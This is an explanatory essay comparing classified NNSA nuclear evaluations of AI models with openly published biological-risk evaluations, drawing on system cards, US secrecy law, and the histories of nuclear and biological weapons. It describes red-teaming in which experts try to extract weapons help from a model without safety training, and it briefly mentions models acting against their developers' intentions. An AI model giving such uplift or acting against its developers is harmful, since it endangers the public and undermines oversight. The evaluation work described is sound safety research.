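# Why nuclear AI risk is assessed in classified government evaluations and biological risk mostly is not

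## What one developer publishes about nuclear and biological risk

Before releasing a new model, companies that build large AI models try to find out whether it could help someone cause a disaster. Much of this work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which can cause mass casualties. The usual method is a risk evaluation, a structured test of what harmful help a model can give. Developers mostly run the biological evaluations themselves, with contractors and academics, and publish the scores. They leave nuclear evaluations largely to US government staff with security clearances, who do not publish their findings.

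Both halves of this arrangement appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the American company Anthropic released in February 2026. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety findings, and this one runs past 200 pages. Nuclear and radiological risk share a single paragraph of five sentences. Anthropic writes there that it runs no internal evaluations of either risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and their laboratories, evaluates the models instead, under a formal partnership that began in February 2024. (Anthropic's own dates do not quite agree: in a post on nuclear safeguards, Anthropic puts the start in "last April".)

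Anthropic does not publish the nuclear evaluation results, and it does not have all of them. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with the company. Even if Anthropic published everything it received, the public would still not see the full results.

The card's section on biological risk begins lower on the same page and continues for about twelve more. Anthropic lists ten evaluations there. For most of them, it describes the task, names who built it, and gives the score that would cause concern and the model's own score, usually in a chart beside those of earlier models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote several of the tests. The consulting firm Deloitte and the scientific contractor Signature Science worked with SecureBio on long virology tasks, and Faculty, a British AI company, helped to build exercises in computational biology.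 Anthropic reports, for instance, that Opus 4.6 scored about 48% on a virology test where human experts average 22%. It also says it is unsure how far help measured in a trial would carry over into the real world, and how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge on paper.

### What the evaluations are for

Anthropic runs these evaluations because it committed to them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on catastrophic risk. The policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards. Two of them covered CBRN weapons when Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reaches the upper one, CBRN-4, if it can substantially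 help a moderately resourced state programme. Staff write up the evidence, a separate internal team criticises it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the upper threshold and released it with the safeguards for the lower one.

That judgement rested mainly on two kinds of trial, because most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. One kind measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. In one such trial, twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology wrote detailed plans for a novel biological workflow, some with the model and some with the internet alone. Expert graders scored the group with the model about twice as high. The other kind is red teaming, in which Anthropic asked more than a dozen virologists, immunologists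 and other specialists to try to get harmful help from the model. For both kinds of trial, Anthropic used a version of the model without the usual safety training, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

The CBRN-4 decision also covers nuclear weapons, the N in the name, but Anthropic's summary of the decision cites only biological evidence, namely scores on biology tasks and laboratory protocols that still contained fatal mistakes when experts wrote them with the model's help. NNSA's findings may have influenced the two executives privately. In the nuclear paragraph, however, Anthropic mentions those findings only as an input to the design of safety measures and doesn't connect them to the threshold. Outsiders can therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning only for the biological part of the decision.

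Outside reviewers writing for MCNAIR examined Anthropic's published finding on chemical and biological weapons for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. They urged the company to develop new evaluations with third parties, enlarge its trials with human participants, and conduct independent risk assessments. Nobody could write a comparable review of the nuclear finding for Opus 4.6, because the card contains no nuclear method or score.

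### The nuclear paragraph in newer cards

Nuclear risk has become less visible in what Anthropic publishes about the models it has released since February 2026. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, lists the areas the company assessed under its policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the danger of a model acting against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, has sections on chemical and biological risk but none on nuclear or radiological risk.

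The thresholds have changed too. The lower one, now called CB-1, still describes people with basic technical backgrounds in almost the same words, but it replaces "CBRN weapons" with chemical and biological weapons that have the potential for catastrophic damage. The new upper threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The change probably dates from the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic adopted that version in February 2026 and first applied it to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of that model's card. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, a periodic document on the combined dangers of all its models, deals with autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, according to thezvi's (2026) commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

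Anthropic also publishes short summaries for its newest models on its Transparency Hub. Those posted by 2 October for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 describe chemical and biological findings but do not mention nuclear weapons, and they neither repeat nor withdraw the February statement (Anthropic, 2026). The summaries condense much longer cards, which may still include a sentence about NNSA.

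The documents indicate that the CB thresholds, which Anthropic now uses to report its models' potential to help with weapons, no longer cover nuclear ability. They don't show that NNSA has stopped work. In February, readers could at least find a paragraph explaining why there were no results. The newer summaries give readers no reason to ask about nuclear results unless they already know about the partnership.

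### Classified and government-run are different things

The Opus 4.6 card treats classified and government-run evaluations together. An evaluation is classified when the law restricts its material or findings to people with clearances, and government-run when officials conduct it, whatever they do with the results. NNSA's evaluation of Claude is both. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy and partnerships at Anthropic, told *WIRED* that the company had placed a version of Claude in a "Top Secret environment" for NNSA to examine, and that NNSA had since red-teamed later models. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* excerpts her remarks.

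Government officials can evaluate an AI model for biological risk without using classified material. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that evaluates the most capable models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it and assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, as Investing News Network reported at the time in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Its listed concerns included biosecurity.

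(CAISI has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the current page of the Commerce Department's standards institute about the same body, which it presents as industry's main point of contact in the US government for arranging tests of commercial systems. The new wording matches a presidential order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", the subject of Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Opus 4.6 card has the older name, CAISI.)

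Biological test results can go unpublished even when they are not classified. CAISI and other parts of the US government spent a week red-teaming Opus 4.6 for biological risk. Anthropic's system card gives the exercise two sentences, which describe what CAISI was looking for but, like the card's nuclear paragraph, report no results. Secrecy also affects Anthropic's own biological work. The company says it has a limited understanding of who might seek biological weapons and what abilities they would need, partly because access to information is restricted.

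Parts of the nuclear work are public too. Anthropic worked with NNSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories to build a classifier, an automatic filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. Anthropic runs the classifier on ordinary Claude traffic and has published its accuracy, which was 96% in preliminary testing. That figure measures how well the filter sorts conversations, not how much a model could help someone build a bomb, but its release shows that a government weapons agency and a private company can agree to publish a test result.

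Researchers without clearances can also use proxy questions, harmless or unclassified questions that stand in for ones too dangerous or too secret to ask. Biologists use them too. SecureBio wrote a set about unusual engineering of harmless organisms because questions about dangerous ones could themselves be an information hazard, true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Anthropic publishes the model's score on this set but considers it only a weak signal of the ability that matters. The two fields do differ, but at several points the difference is only one of degree.

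### Four possible explanations

Anthropic says it needs NNSA because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company would find it hard to evaluate the risk alone. This explanation could refer to a legal obstacle or a lack of knowledge, and the two have different consequences.

The legal explanation starts from the US Atomic Energy Act, which treats information on nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, secret unless the government declassifies it. An evaluator needs to know the right answers to grade a model, so a company that assembled a good answer key for weapon design could end up with material it has no right to keep or publish. If the law is the main cause, a developer with secure premises and staff with security clearances could do much of the evaluation itself, but it might still be unable to publish the scores.

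Even without legal restrictions, a shortage of experts could keep nuclear evaluations inside government. Evaluators have to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and people with experience designing nuclear weapons work, or used to work, for governments, so a developer would have few people to hire. For biology, Anthropic could recruit molecular biologists for its uplift trial and virologists for its red teaming, and could pay outside firms to write the tests.

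A third possibility is that AI developers have inherited an older division of labour. Governments developed nuclear weapons in secret and kept control of the laboratories, while most biological research grew up in universities and companies whose researchers routinely publish. The government is therefore the obvious place for a developer to seek help with nuclear risk, whereas for biological risk it can consult a large professional community already used to open debate. Such habits can outlast the reasons for them, so if this explanation is right, the present arrangement could be stricter or looser than the danger warrants.

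The last explanation is that a model's advice might remove a larger share of the difficulty in biology than in nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are extremely hard to produce and which governments guard. Pathogens multiply, and much of the equipment for handling them is found in ordinary laboratories. If so, a developer with limited staff would sensibly spend its effort on biology. Anthropic writes that it concentrates on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics.

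Anthropic's treatment of chemical weapons gives this last explanation some support. Restricted Data covers nuclear information, not nerve agents, and there are plenty of chemists outside government. Even so, Anthropic ran no specific chemical evaluations of its own on Opus 4.6. It relied on partners and monitoring, explaining that it prioritizes biological risks. A developer may therefore leave a risk to others simply because it ranks that risk lower, and the legal barrier around nuclear knowledge may not be the only reason Anthropic doesn't run nuclear evaluations itself.

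## Why nuclear weapons knowledge is secret by law and held by the government

The United States protects most of its secrets under executive orders, which presidents can revise, but Congress put nuclear secrets under their own statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the 1954 Act that replaced it were the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history from the early 2000s.

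Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before any law required it. In 1939 physicists realised that splitting uranium atoms might make an extremely powerful bomb possible, and Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, pressed his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. A government advisory committee did not want to impose controls, but researchers withheld several important papers anyway, and from June 1940 a panel of scientists reviewed papers on nuclear fission before journals printed them. One of the withheld papers reported how well carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists made errors in similar measurements and turned to a material they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

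The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, imposed strict secrecy on many employees of private companies and universities. Congress kept those controls in 1946, when it moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. This history fits the suggestion that AI developers have inherited an old division of labour, although criminal penalties now enforce it.

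### Secret from the moment of creation

The Act's central category is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's rules for applying the Act, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Data that the government has declassified are no longer Restricted Data.

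This definition depends only on subject matter, so it covers a new calculation about a weapon as soon as someone writes it down, even if that person has never worked for the government and no official has seen the calculation. People who work with the Act call such information "born classified".

Officials make their main decision later, when they consider what to release. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the sections that follow it require the Commission to determine from time to time which Restricted Data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now perform the Commission's functions. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense departments must agree on the release, and the President settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data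 into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

Read literally, the definition would cover much of the civilian nuclear industry, but the department narrows it with a list of presumptions. Officials presume that basic physics and chemistry, most information on civilian power reactors, and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing the material are classified. An AI developer can therefore write and publish an ordinary test of nuclear physics, but the law becomes an obstacle as the questions get closer to what a weapon builder would need to know.

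The regulations also qualify the idea that information is born classified. New information within the definition counts as Restricted Data only until the department's Director of Classification rules on it, and the Director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. If private people generated the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and they must do so in writing and announce the decision publicly without giving details. The rule refers to information "privately generated by persons in the United States", which does not clearly cover the output of an AI model. A developer whose model produced something that looked like a weapon design might not know the output's legal status until the department decided.

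### Access, penalties and publication

Under the U.S. Code, people may see Restricted Data only with authorisation, which requires a finding that their access will not endanger the country's defence and security. For weapon design information, they need a Department of Energy Q clearance and must also complete training before they see it. Contractors' employees can qualify, so the law doesn't exclude private companies as such.

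Penalties for disclosure depend on what the person intended or had reason to believe. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who shares the data to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who only has reason to believe the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. Both clauses apply to people who hold the information "lawfully or unlawfully", so they can cover someone who never had a clearance. An evaluator who discussed a model's answers with a colleague in good faith might fall outside both. Someone who posted accurate answers online, where any foreign government could read them, would have a weaker defence.

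Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who plans to release a document that may contain Restricted Data must first have the Department of Energy review it. Even a developer with cleared staff and secure premises would therefore need the department's approval to publish the nuclear part of its system card. The regulations, however, encourage authors who want to make as much public as possible to put secret material in a classified addendum, so a partly public report on a nuclear evaluation is legally conceivable.

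(The Act is more secure than the regulations under it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed a renewable five-year expiry date for several sets of rules, including these. The department withdrew that version in July and is continuing through the ordinary rulemaking process, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the regulations lapsed, the statute's definition and penalties would remain.)

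### How other secrets work

Most other national security information comes under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. The order sets four conditions for classifying information. An authorised official must decide to classify it. The government must own it, control it, or have had it produced. It must belong to one of the order's listed categories, and the official must expect its disclosure to damage national security.

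For AI evaluations, the second condition matters most. A company's own biological test results do not become secret under the order just because they are alarming, since the government neither produced them nor controls them. Information can be Restricted Data without meeting this condition. Officials can also set a date or event after which ordinary classified information is automatically released, but documents containing Restricted Data stay secret until someone with the authority reviews them.

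Some unclassified nuclear information is controlled too. Under the regulations in 10 CFR Part 810, American companies need authorisation from the Department of Energy before they give foreigners certain kinds of nuclear technology or assistance, although published information is exempt. The government also restricts sensitive government material, such as security arrangements at nuclear sites, under a separate category called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. Neither set of rules would stop a developer from asking its model questions, but Part 810 could affect a company that let foreign staff or contractors work on detailed nuclear technology.

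### Where the designers work

Three government-owned laboratories, run by contractors for NNSA, hold most of the United States' experience in designing nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia designs most of the other components.

The law prevents a private profession of nuclear weapon designers from forming outside the government's laboratories. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* forbids anyone, in the United States or abroad, to "participate in the development of" a nuclear weapon outside the government's programme. Another section of the Code sets a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. No firm can lawfully sell weapon designs, so AI companies have no commercial pool of designers to recruit from. Designers who leave the laboratories can take other jobs, but the penalties for disclosing what they know still apply.

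The laboratories also hold evidence that an outsider could not recreate. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) argues that the hardest part of designing a weapon is being confident that it will work as expected. American and Soviet designers gained that confidence from thousands of test explosions, which they used to correct their equations and train their judgement. Even with excellent physicists, a private evaluator would have no comparable evidence for checking a model's answer.

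American evaluators would also find it hard to get help from an allied government. The Act permits exchanges of Restricted Data with other countries only under formal agreements, so evaluators couldn't simply send their nuclear questions and answers to another country's AI institute. The Act also allows the United States to help a partner improve its weapon designs only if that partner has already made substantial progress in developing them.

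### The answer-key problem

A developer without cleared staff can check its model's answers to detailed questions about weapon design against the open literature, but published accounts contain errors, and the government does not correct them. The developer might therefore mark a correct answer wrong or accept one that repeats a common mistake.

The regulations forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, or to comment on whether it is classified. A weapon builder can make only limited use of a true statement mixed in with many false ones without knowing which is true, and an expert who confirms it supplies that missing information. The rule also has to cover false statements, because if experts corrected mistakes and stayed silent only about correct statements, their silence would reveal which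 statements were correct. The same reasoning applies to an AI model's output.

Scores can leak information in the same way. If a developer submits twenty of its model's answers and learns only that eighteen were correct, it can assume that each has a 90% chance of being right. This may be one reason NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics. NNSA can reduce the leak by keeping the questions and the model's answers to itself, but then the developer doesn't know which abilities produced the score.

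A developer that builds its answer key entirely from public facts could still produce classified information, because a large collection of unclassified facts can become classified if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. A good answer key is selective and complete by design. The same reasoning applies to a capable model, which might put together scattered public facts that no single author had combined.

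The legal and practical reasons for NNSA's role therefore reinforce each other. Because the law keeps the answers secret, outsiders cannot gain the expertise to judge them, and insiders who have that expertise are not allowed to share their judgement.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the government tested how much protection this secrecy gives. Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964 to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The name reflected the worry that an unknown number of countries would follow the first four nuclear powers. The laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates (National Security Archive, 2025). A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the next year.

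The participants could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They still received Q clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be born classified. The organisers dealt with the answer-key problem by having the supervising committee communicate only in writing, so that a surprised look would not tell the participants whether they were on the right track.

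The physicists finished their design in late 1966, after about three person-years of work, and staged a hypothetical test of it in April 1967. They learned how they had done only after their final briefing at Livermore, from James Frank, a senior weapon designer. One of them recalled decades later that Frank said the device would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

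It is unclear how far to trust that verdict. Wellerstein points out that the declassified summary report leaves out almost all the evidence on whether the design would have worked. The surviving lines of an internal critique describe confidence in the expected yield as unwarranted, and mention that calculations using computer codes the physicists did not have disagreed with two of their numbers. Wellerstein concludes that nobody should cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. His hunch is that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most, well below the dozen or so he thinks the organisers would have considered militarily significant.

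Documents that the National Security Archive released in 2025 somewhat weaken Wellerstein's doubts. Frank told officials at classified briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department announcement of one briefing described the result as a workable design. Both statements give conclusions without the calculations behind them. The experiment probably shows that able physicists could make substantial progress toward a bomb without secret information, but outsiders can't tell how close its physicists came to a reliable weapon.

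Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore had chosen these from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also didn't have to build anything, and the main obstacle to building a weapon was already getting fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium at its core. The experiment suggests what a talented team could do without an AI model. If the open literature took such people most of the way to a design in three years, a model could be dangerous without revealing a secret, by shortening the work or letting less gifted people do it.

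The arrangement also resembles NNSA's evaluation of Claude. People without access to secrets produced the answers, and cleared experts judged them. Frank told his audiences that the only unclassified facts were that the physicists had used open sources and that they had succeeded.

### The Progressive case

In 1979, the government tried to enforce the idea of born-classified information against *The Progressive*, a political monthly that planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no clearance and had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The Department of Energy argued that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of where he had found the information. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge blocked publication while the case continued.

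The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. No higher court decided whether the government can suppress weapon information that a private citizen worked out independently, so an AI developer today would face the same legal uncertainty as the magazine.

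Secrecy had failed to contain the general ideas, and the lawsuit drew attention to them. By suing, the government also indicated that Morland's account was close enough to the truth to be worth suppressing, which officials may not say under the no-comment rule. The risk of confirming information this way may make officials reluctant to publicly challenge individual pieces of it, whether they come from a journalist or a model. The case is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have used the article to build a hydrogen bomb, because Morland explained principles, and a working weapon also requires a great deal of engineering that the article didn't contain.

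### What documents cannot convey

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed that objection in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that this skill is crucial to making nuclear weapons. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft, even with all the documents. In that limited sense, MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

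Frank had made a related point at the Nth Country briefings. He accepted that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would think knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. Many people after the war had believed that a spy could carry away the secret of the atomic bomb on a few sheets of paper. The National Security Archive, citing MacKenzie and Spinardi, explains that judgement among weapon designers is also partly collective, because senior colleagues review what individuals propose. The three young physicists at Livermore had no such colleagues to correct them, which may be why their critics distrusted their confidence in the yield.

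If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a model that has read every public document still lacks much of what a weapons programme needs, and even a leak of classified documents would help a newcomer less than the secrecy laws imply. But the Livermore physicists made at least some progress without experienced teachers, and a model, unlike a document, can answer follow-up questions and help a user find a mistake. MacKenzie and Spinardi had no reason in 1995 to consider whether that kind of conversation could replace some of an experienced designer's guidance.

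NNSA is also harder to replace if much of the knowledge is in the judgement of people who have designed weapons. Even if Congress declassified the documents, outside evaluators would still need those people to say whether a model's advice would work.

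## Why biological knowledge stayed mostly open

The United States once developed biological weapons in secret too. The Army began the work in 1943, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where its scientists learned to grow disease agents in bulk, store them and spread them. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the offensive programme and restricted the military to defensive research, such as vaccines. The Army destroyed its stocks, and some of the laboratories at Fort Detrick went to cancer researchers. The United States also joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

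After that, no American institution trained people to design them. NNSA's laboratories still look after a nuclear arsenal and pass their knowledge on to new staff, but a scientist who was 25 when Nixon closed the biological programme would now be over 80. An AI developer looking for official help with biological risk will find many government scientists who study defences against these weapons and almost none who have built one. (The Soviet Union also joined the Convention, then secretly expanded its own programme. Nixon's decision explains where American expertise is now, not how many such weapons the world had.)

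The end of the programme mattered more because its skills also existed elsewhere. Vaccine researchers need to know how a pathogen infects people and escapes their immune systems, drug companies grow microbes in large tanks, and hospitals identify dangerous bacteria every day. Most pathogens also occur in nature, so doctors and vets would have had to study them even if nobody had thought of using them as weapons. A government that tried to keep this knowledge secret would have severely damaged its own medicine, whereas hardly anyone outside a weapons programme needs to know how to make plutonium explode.

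Some of the old programme's knowledge had few peaceful uses, particularly its work on turning a culture of microbes into a weapon. The government did not consistently guard even this knowledge. In early 2002, after someone sent letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists, officials withdrew more than 6,600 technical reports from public release. Most of the reports were about making biological and chemical weapons, and officials could not recall the copies that people already had.

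### Open unless classified

No American statute makes biological information secret from the moment someone writes it down, as the Atomic Energy Act does for Restricted Data. Federal policy is to keep the results of government-funded "fundamental research" unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. President Reagan set out this policy in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and it should consider whether to do so before it awards the grant. Agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

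Reagan's directive came out of a dispute about Soviet spying and had little to do with biology. Officials worried that the Eastern Bloc was collecting American technology from universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The directive accepted that finding and added that American science owed its strength to the free exchange of ideas.

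Later administrations kept the policy. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, told his department that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The policy had sceptics from the start. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The exception for statutes is large, since Congress can impose any restriction the Constitution allows.

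Section 1.7 of President Obama's Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". Some basic biology could still qualify for classification. A study of how a virus escapes a vaccine, for example, could have an obvious connection to biological weapons, and the order lists weapons of mass destruction among the subjects that officials may classify. But officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, which excludes much of biology.

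### What the government does classify

The Department of Health and Human Services funds most of the government's biomedical research through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but until December 2001 it had no power of its own to classify new information. Two months after the anthrax letters, President Bush gave the health secretary the power to classify information up to Secret, the middle of three classification levels. By then, the Department of Energy and its predecessors had been classifying nuclear research for more than half a century.

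Classified biological work has mostly been defensive. The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory, is at Fort Detrick, where the Army once made biological weapons. Some of its scientists analyse evidence from suspected biological crimes for the FBI. Others study how dangerous particular agents would be in an attack, and the department has used such work in its bioterrorism risk assessment. The government keeps part of this research secret because a precise account of which attacks would succeed, and why, would help an attacker.

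Defensive research of this kind can be hard to tell from weapons research. The Convention allows work with dangerous agents for protective purposes, but scientists who want to know how well a weapon would work may have to make something close to one. In the early 2000s, arms control specialists objected to the plans for the centre partly for this reason. If the work is secret, other countries have to take the American government's word about what it is for.

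One secret project, Bacchus, came close to being a biological version of the Nth Country Experiment. Around 1999 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, had a small team buy ordinary commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could assemble a germ factory without attracting attention. The team built one undetected and used it to make harmless microbes. *The New York Times* made the project public in September 2001. Unlike the physicists at Livermore, the Bacchus team had to build and run a factory, so its result is better evidence about practical obstacles. It is weaker evidence about what amateurs could do, because a defence agency had picked the team for the job.

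The government knows things about biological weapons that AI developers don't, especially about who has tried to make them and which attacks would work. But a developer doesn't need these secrets to check whether a model has answered a virology question correctly, because it can ask a virologist.

### Controlling organisms

The strictest controls in American law apply to dangerous organisms and the places that hold them. In 1995 a man in Ohio with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded the next year by regulating transfers of the most dangerous agents, and after the anthrax letters it extended the rules to possession and use. The health and agriculture departments run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program, which covers several dozen pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register and accept inspections, and the FBI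 checks each person who will have access.

A scientist in a registered laboratory can still publish her findings on a listed organism without the programme's approval. The programme's designers assumed that readers of her paper would not have the organism. That assumption is weaker now that companies make DNA to order, because a published genetic sequence can sometimes help someone obtain a restricted organism. The programme has partly adapted by covering genetic material from which certain viruses could be produced directly, but the sequences themselves remain public.

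### The bird flu papers

The most serious attempt to keep biological results out of print began in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans and did not pass easily between them, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

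The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never before asked journals to withhold results. The board hoped the government would find a way to share the omitted details with scientists and health officials who needed them, for instance to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The editors said they would consider cutting the papers if such a system existed.

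No such system existed, and nobody managed to build one in the following months. Reagan's directive offered only classification, which was useless here because Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, he had already described his results at a conference in Malta, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the drafts. Even if officials could have classified the papers, most of the world's flu scientists had no American security clearance and could not have read them.

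Sharing the details privately without classifying them raised other difficulties. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request unclassified government documents, so an agency that held the details might have had to release them. Export rules exempt openly published research, and a paper with secret parts could lose that exemption. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*; he applied under protest and received one. Someone would also have had to decide who should see the details. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had supplied virus samples and had a strong claim to the results, but details shared with health ministries and laboratories around the world would probably have leaked before long.

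In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu researchers, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The NSABB reviewed revised versions at the end of March and now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The board explained that the new versions did not appear to immediately enable misuse of the research, and that the findings could help with monitoring and international cooperation. Fouchier had also made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, although many readers of the early news reports had assumed they had. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

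It is hard to know whether the board gave way more because it accepted the arguments about risk or because there was no practical alternative. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that NIH had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to favour publication. The six votes against Fouchier's paper suggest that the revisions did not settle the matter even among people who had read them closely. But everyone involved learned that the risks of a project's results should be considered before the work is finished.

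### Reviewing experiments in advance

On the day the board began its March meeting, the government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", which is research with legitimate aims whose results someone could readily misuse. Funding agencies were to identify such projects early and agree on precautions with the scientists. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on fifteen biological agents. Officials later had universities do some of the reviewing and set up a separate process for research on pathogens that might cause pandemics.

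A 2024 policy combined these rules. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The replacement came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

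Under its new policy, the United States Government (2026) will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could do society significant harm. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists must first assess their own proposals, and those who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The older policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but the new one can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

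Some scientists who had wanted stricter rules are unhappy with these. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, thinks the wording is so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to frighten researchers away from infectious disease altogether. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report that includes both comments, adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy.

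The policy mostly does not cover AI developers. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concerns is involved. It applies once someone plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene agencies to monitor how AI and biology are combining, but a company does not need their permission to test its own model on virology.

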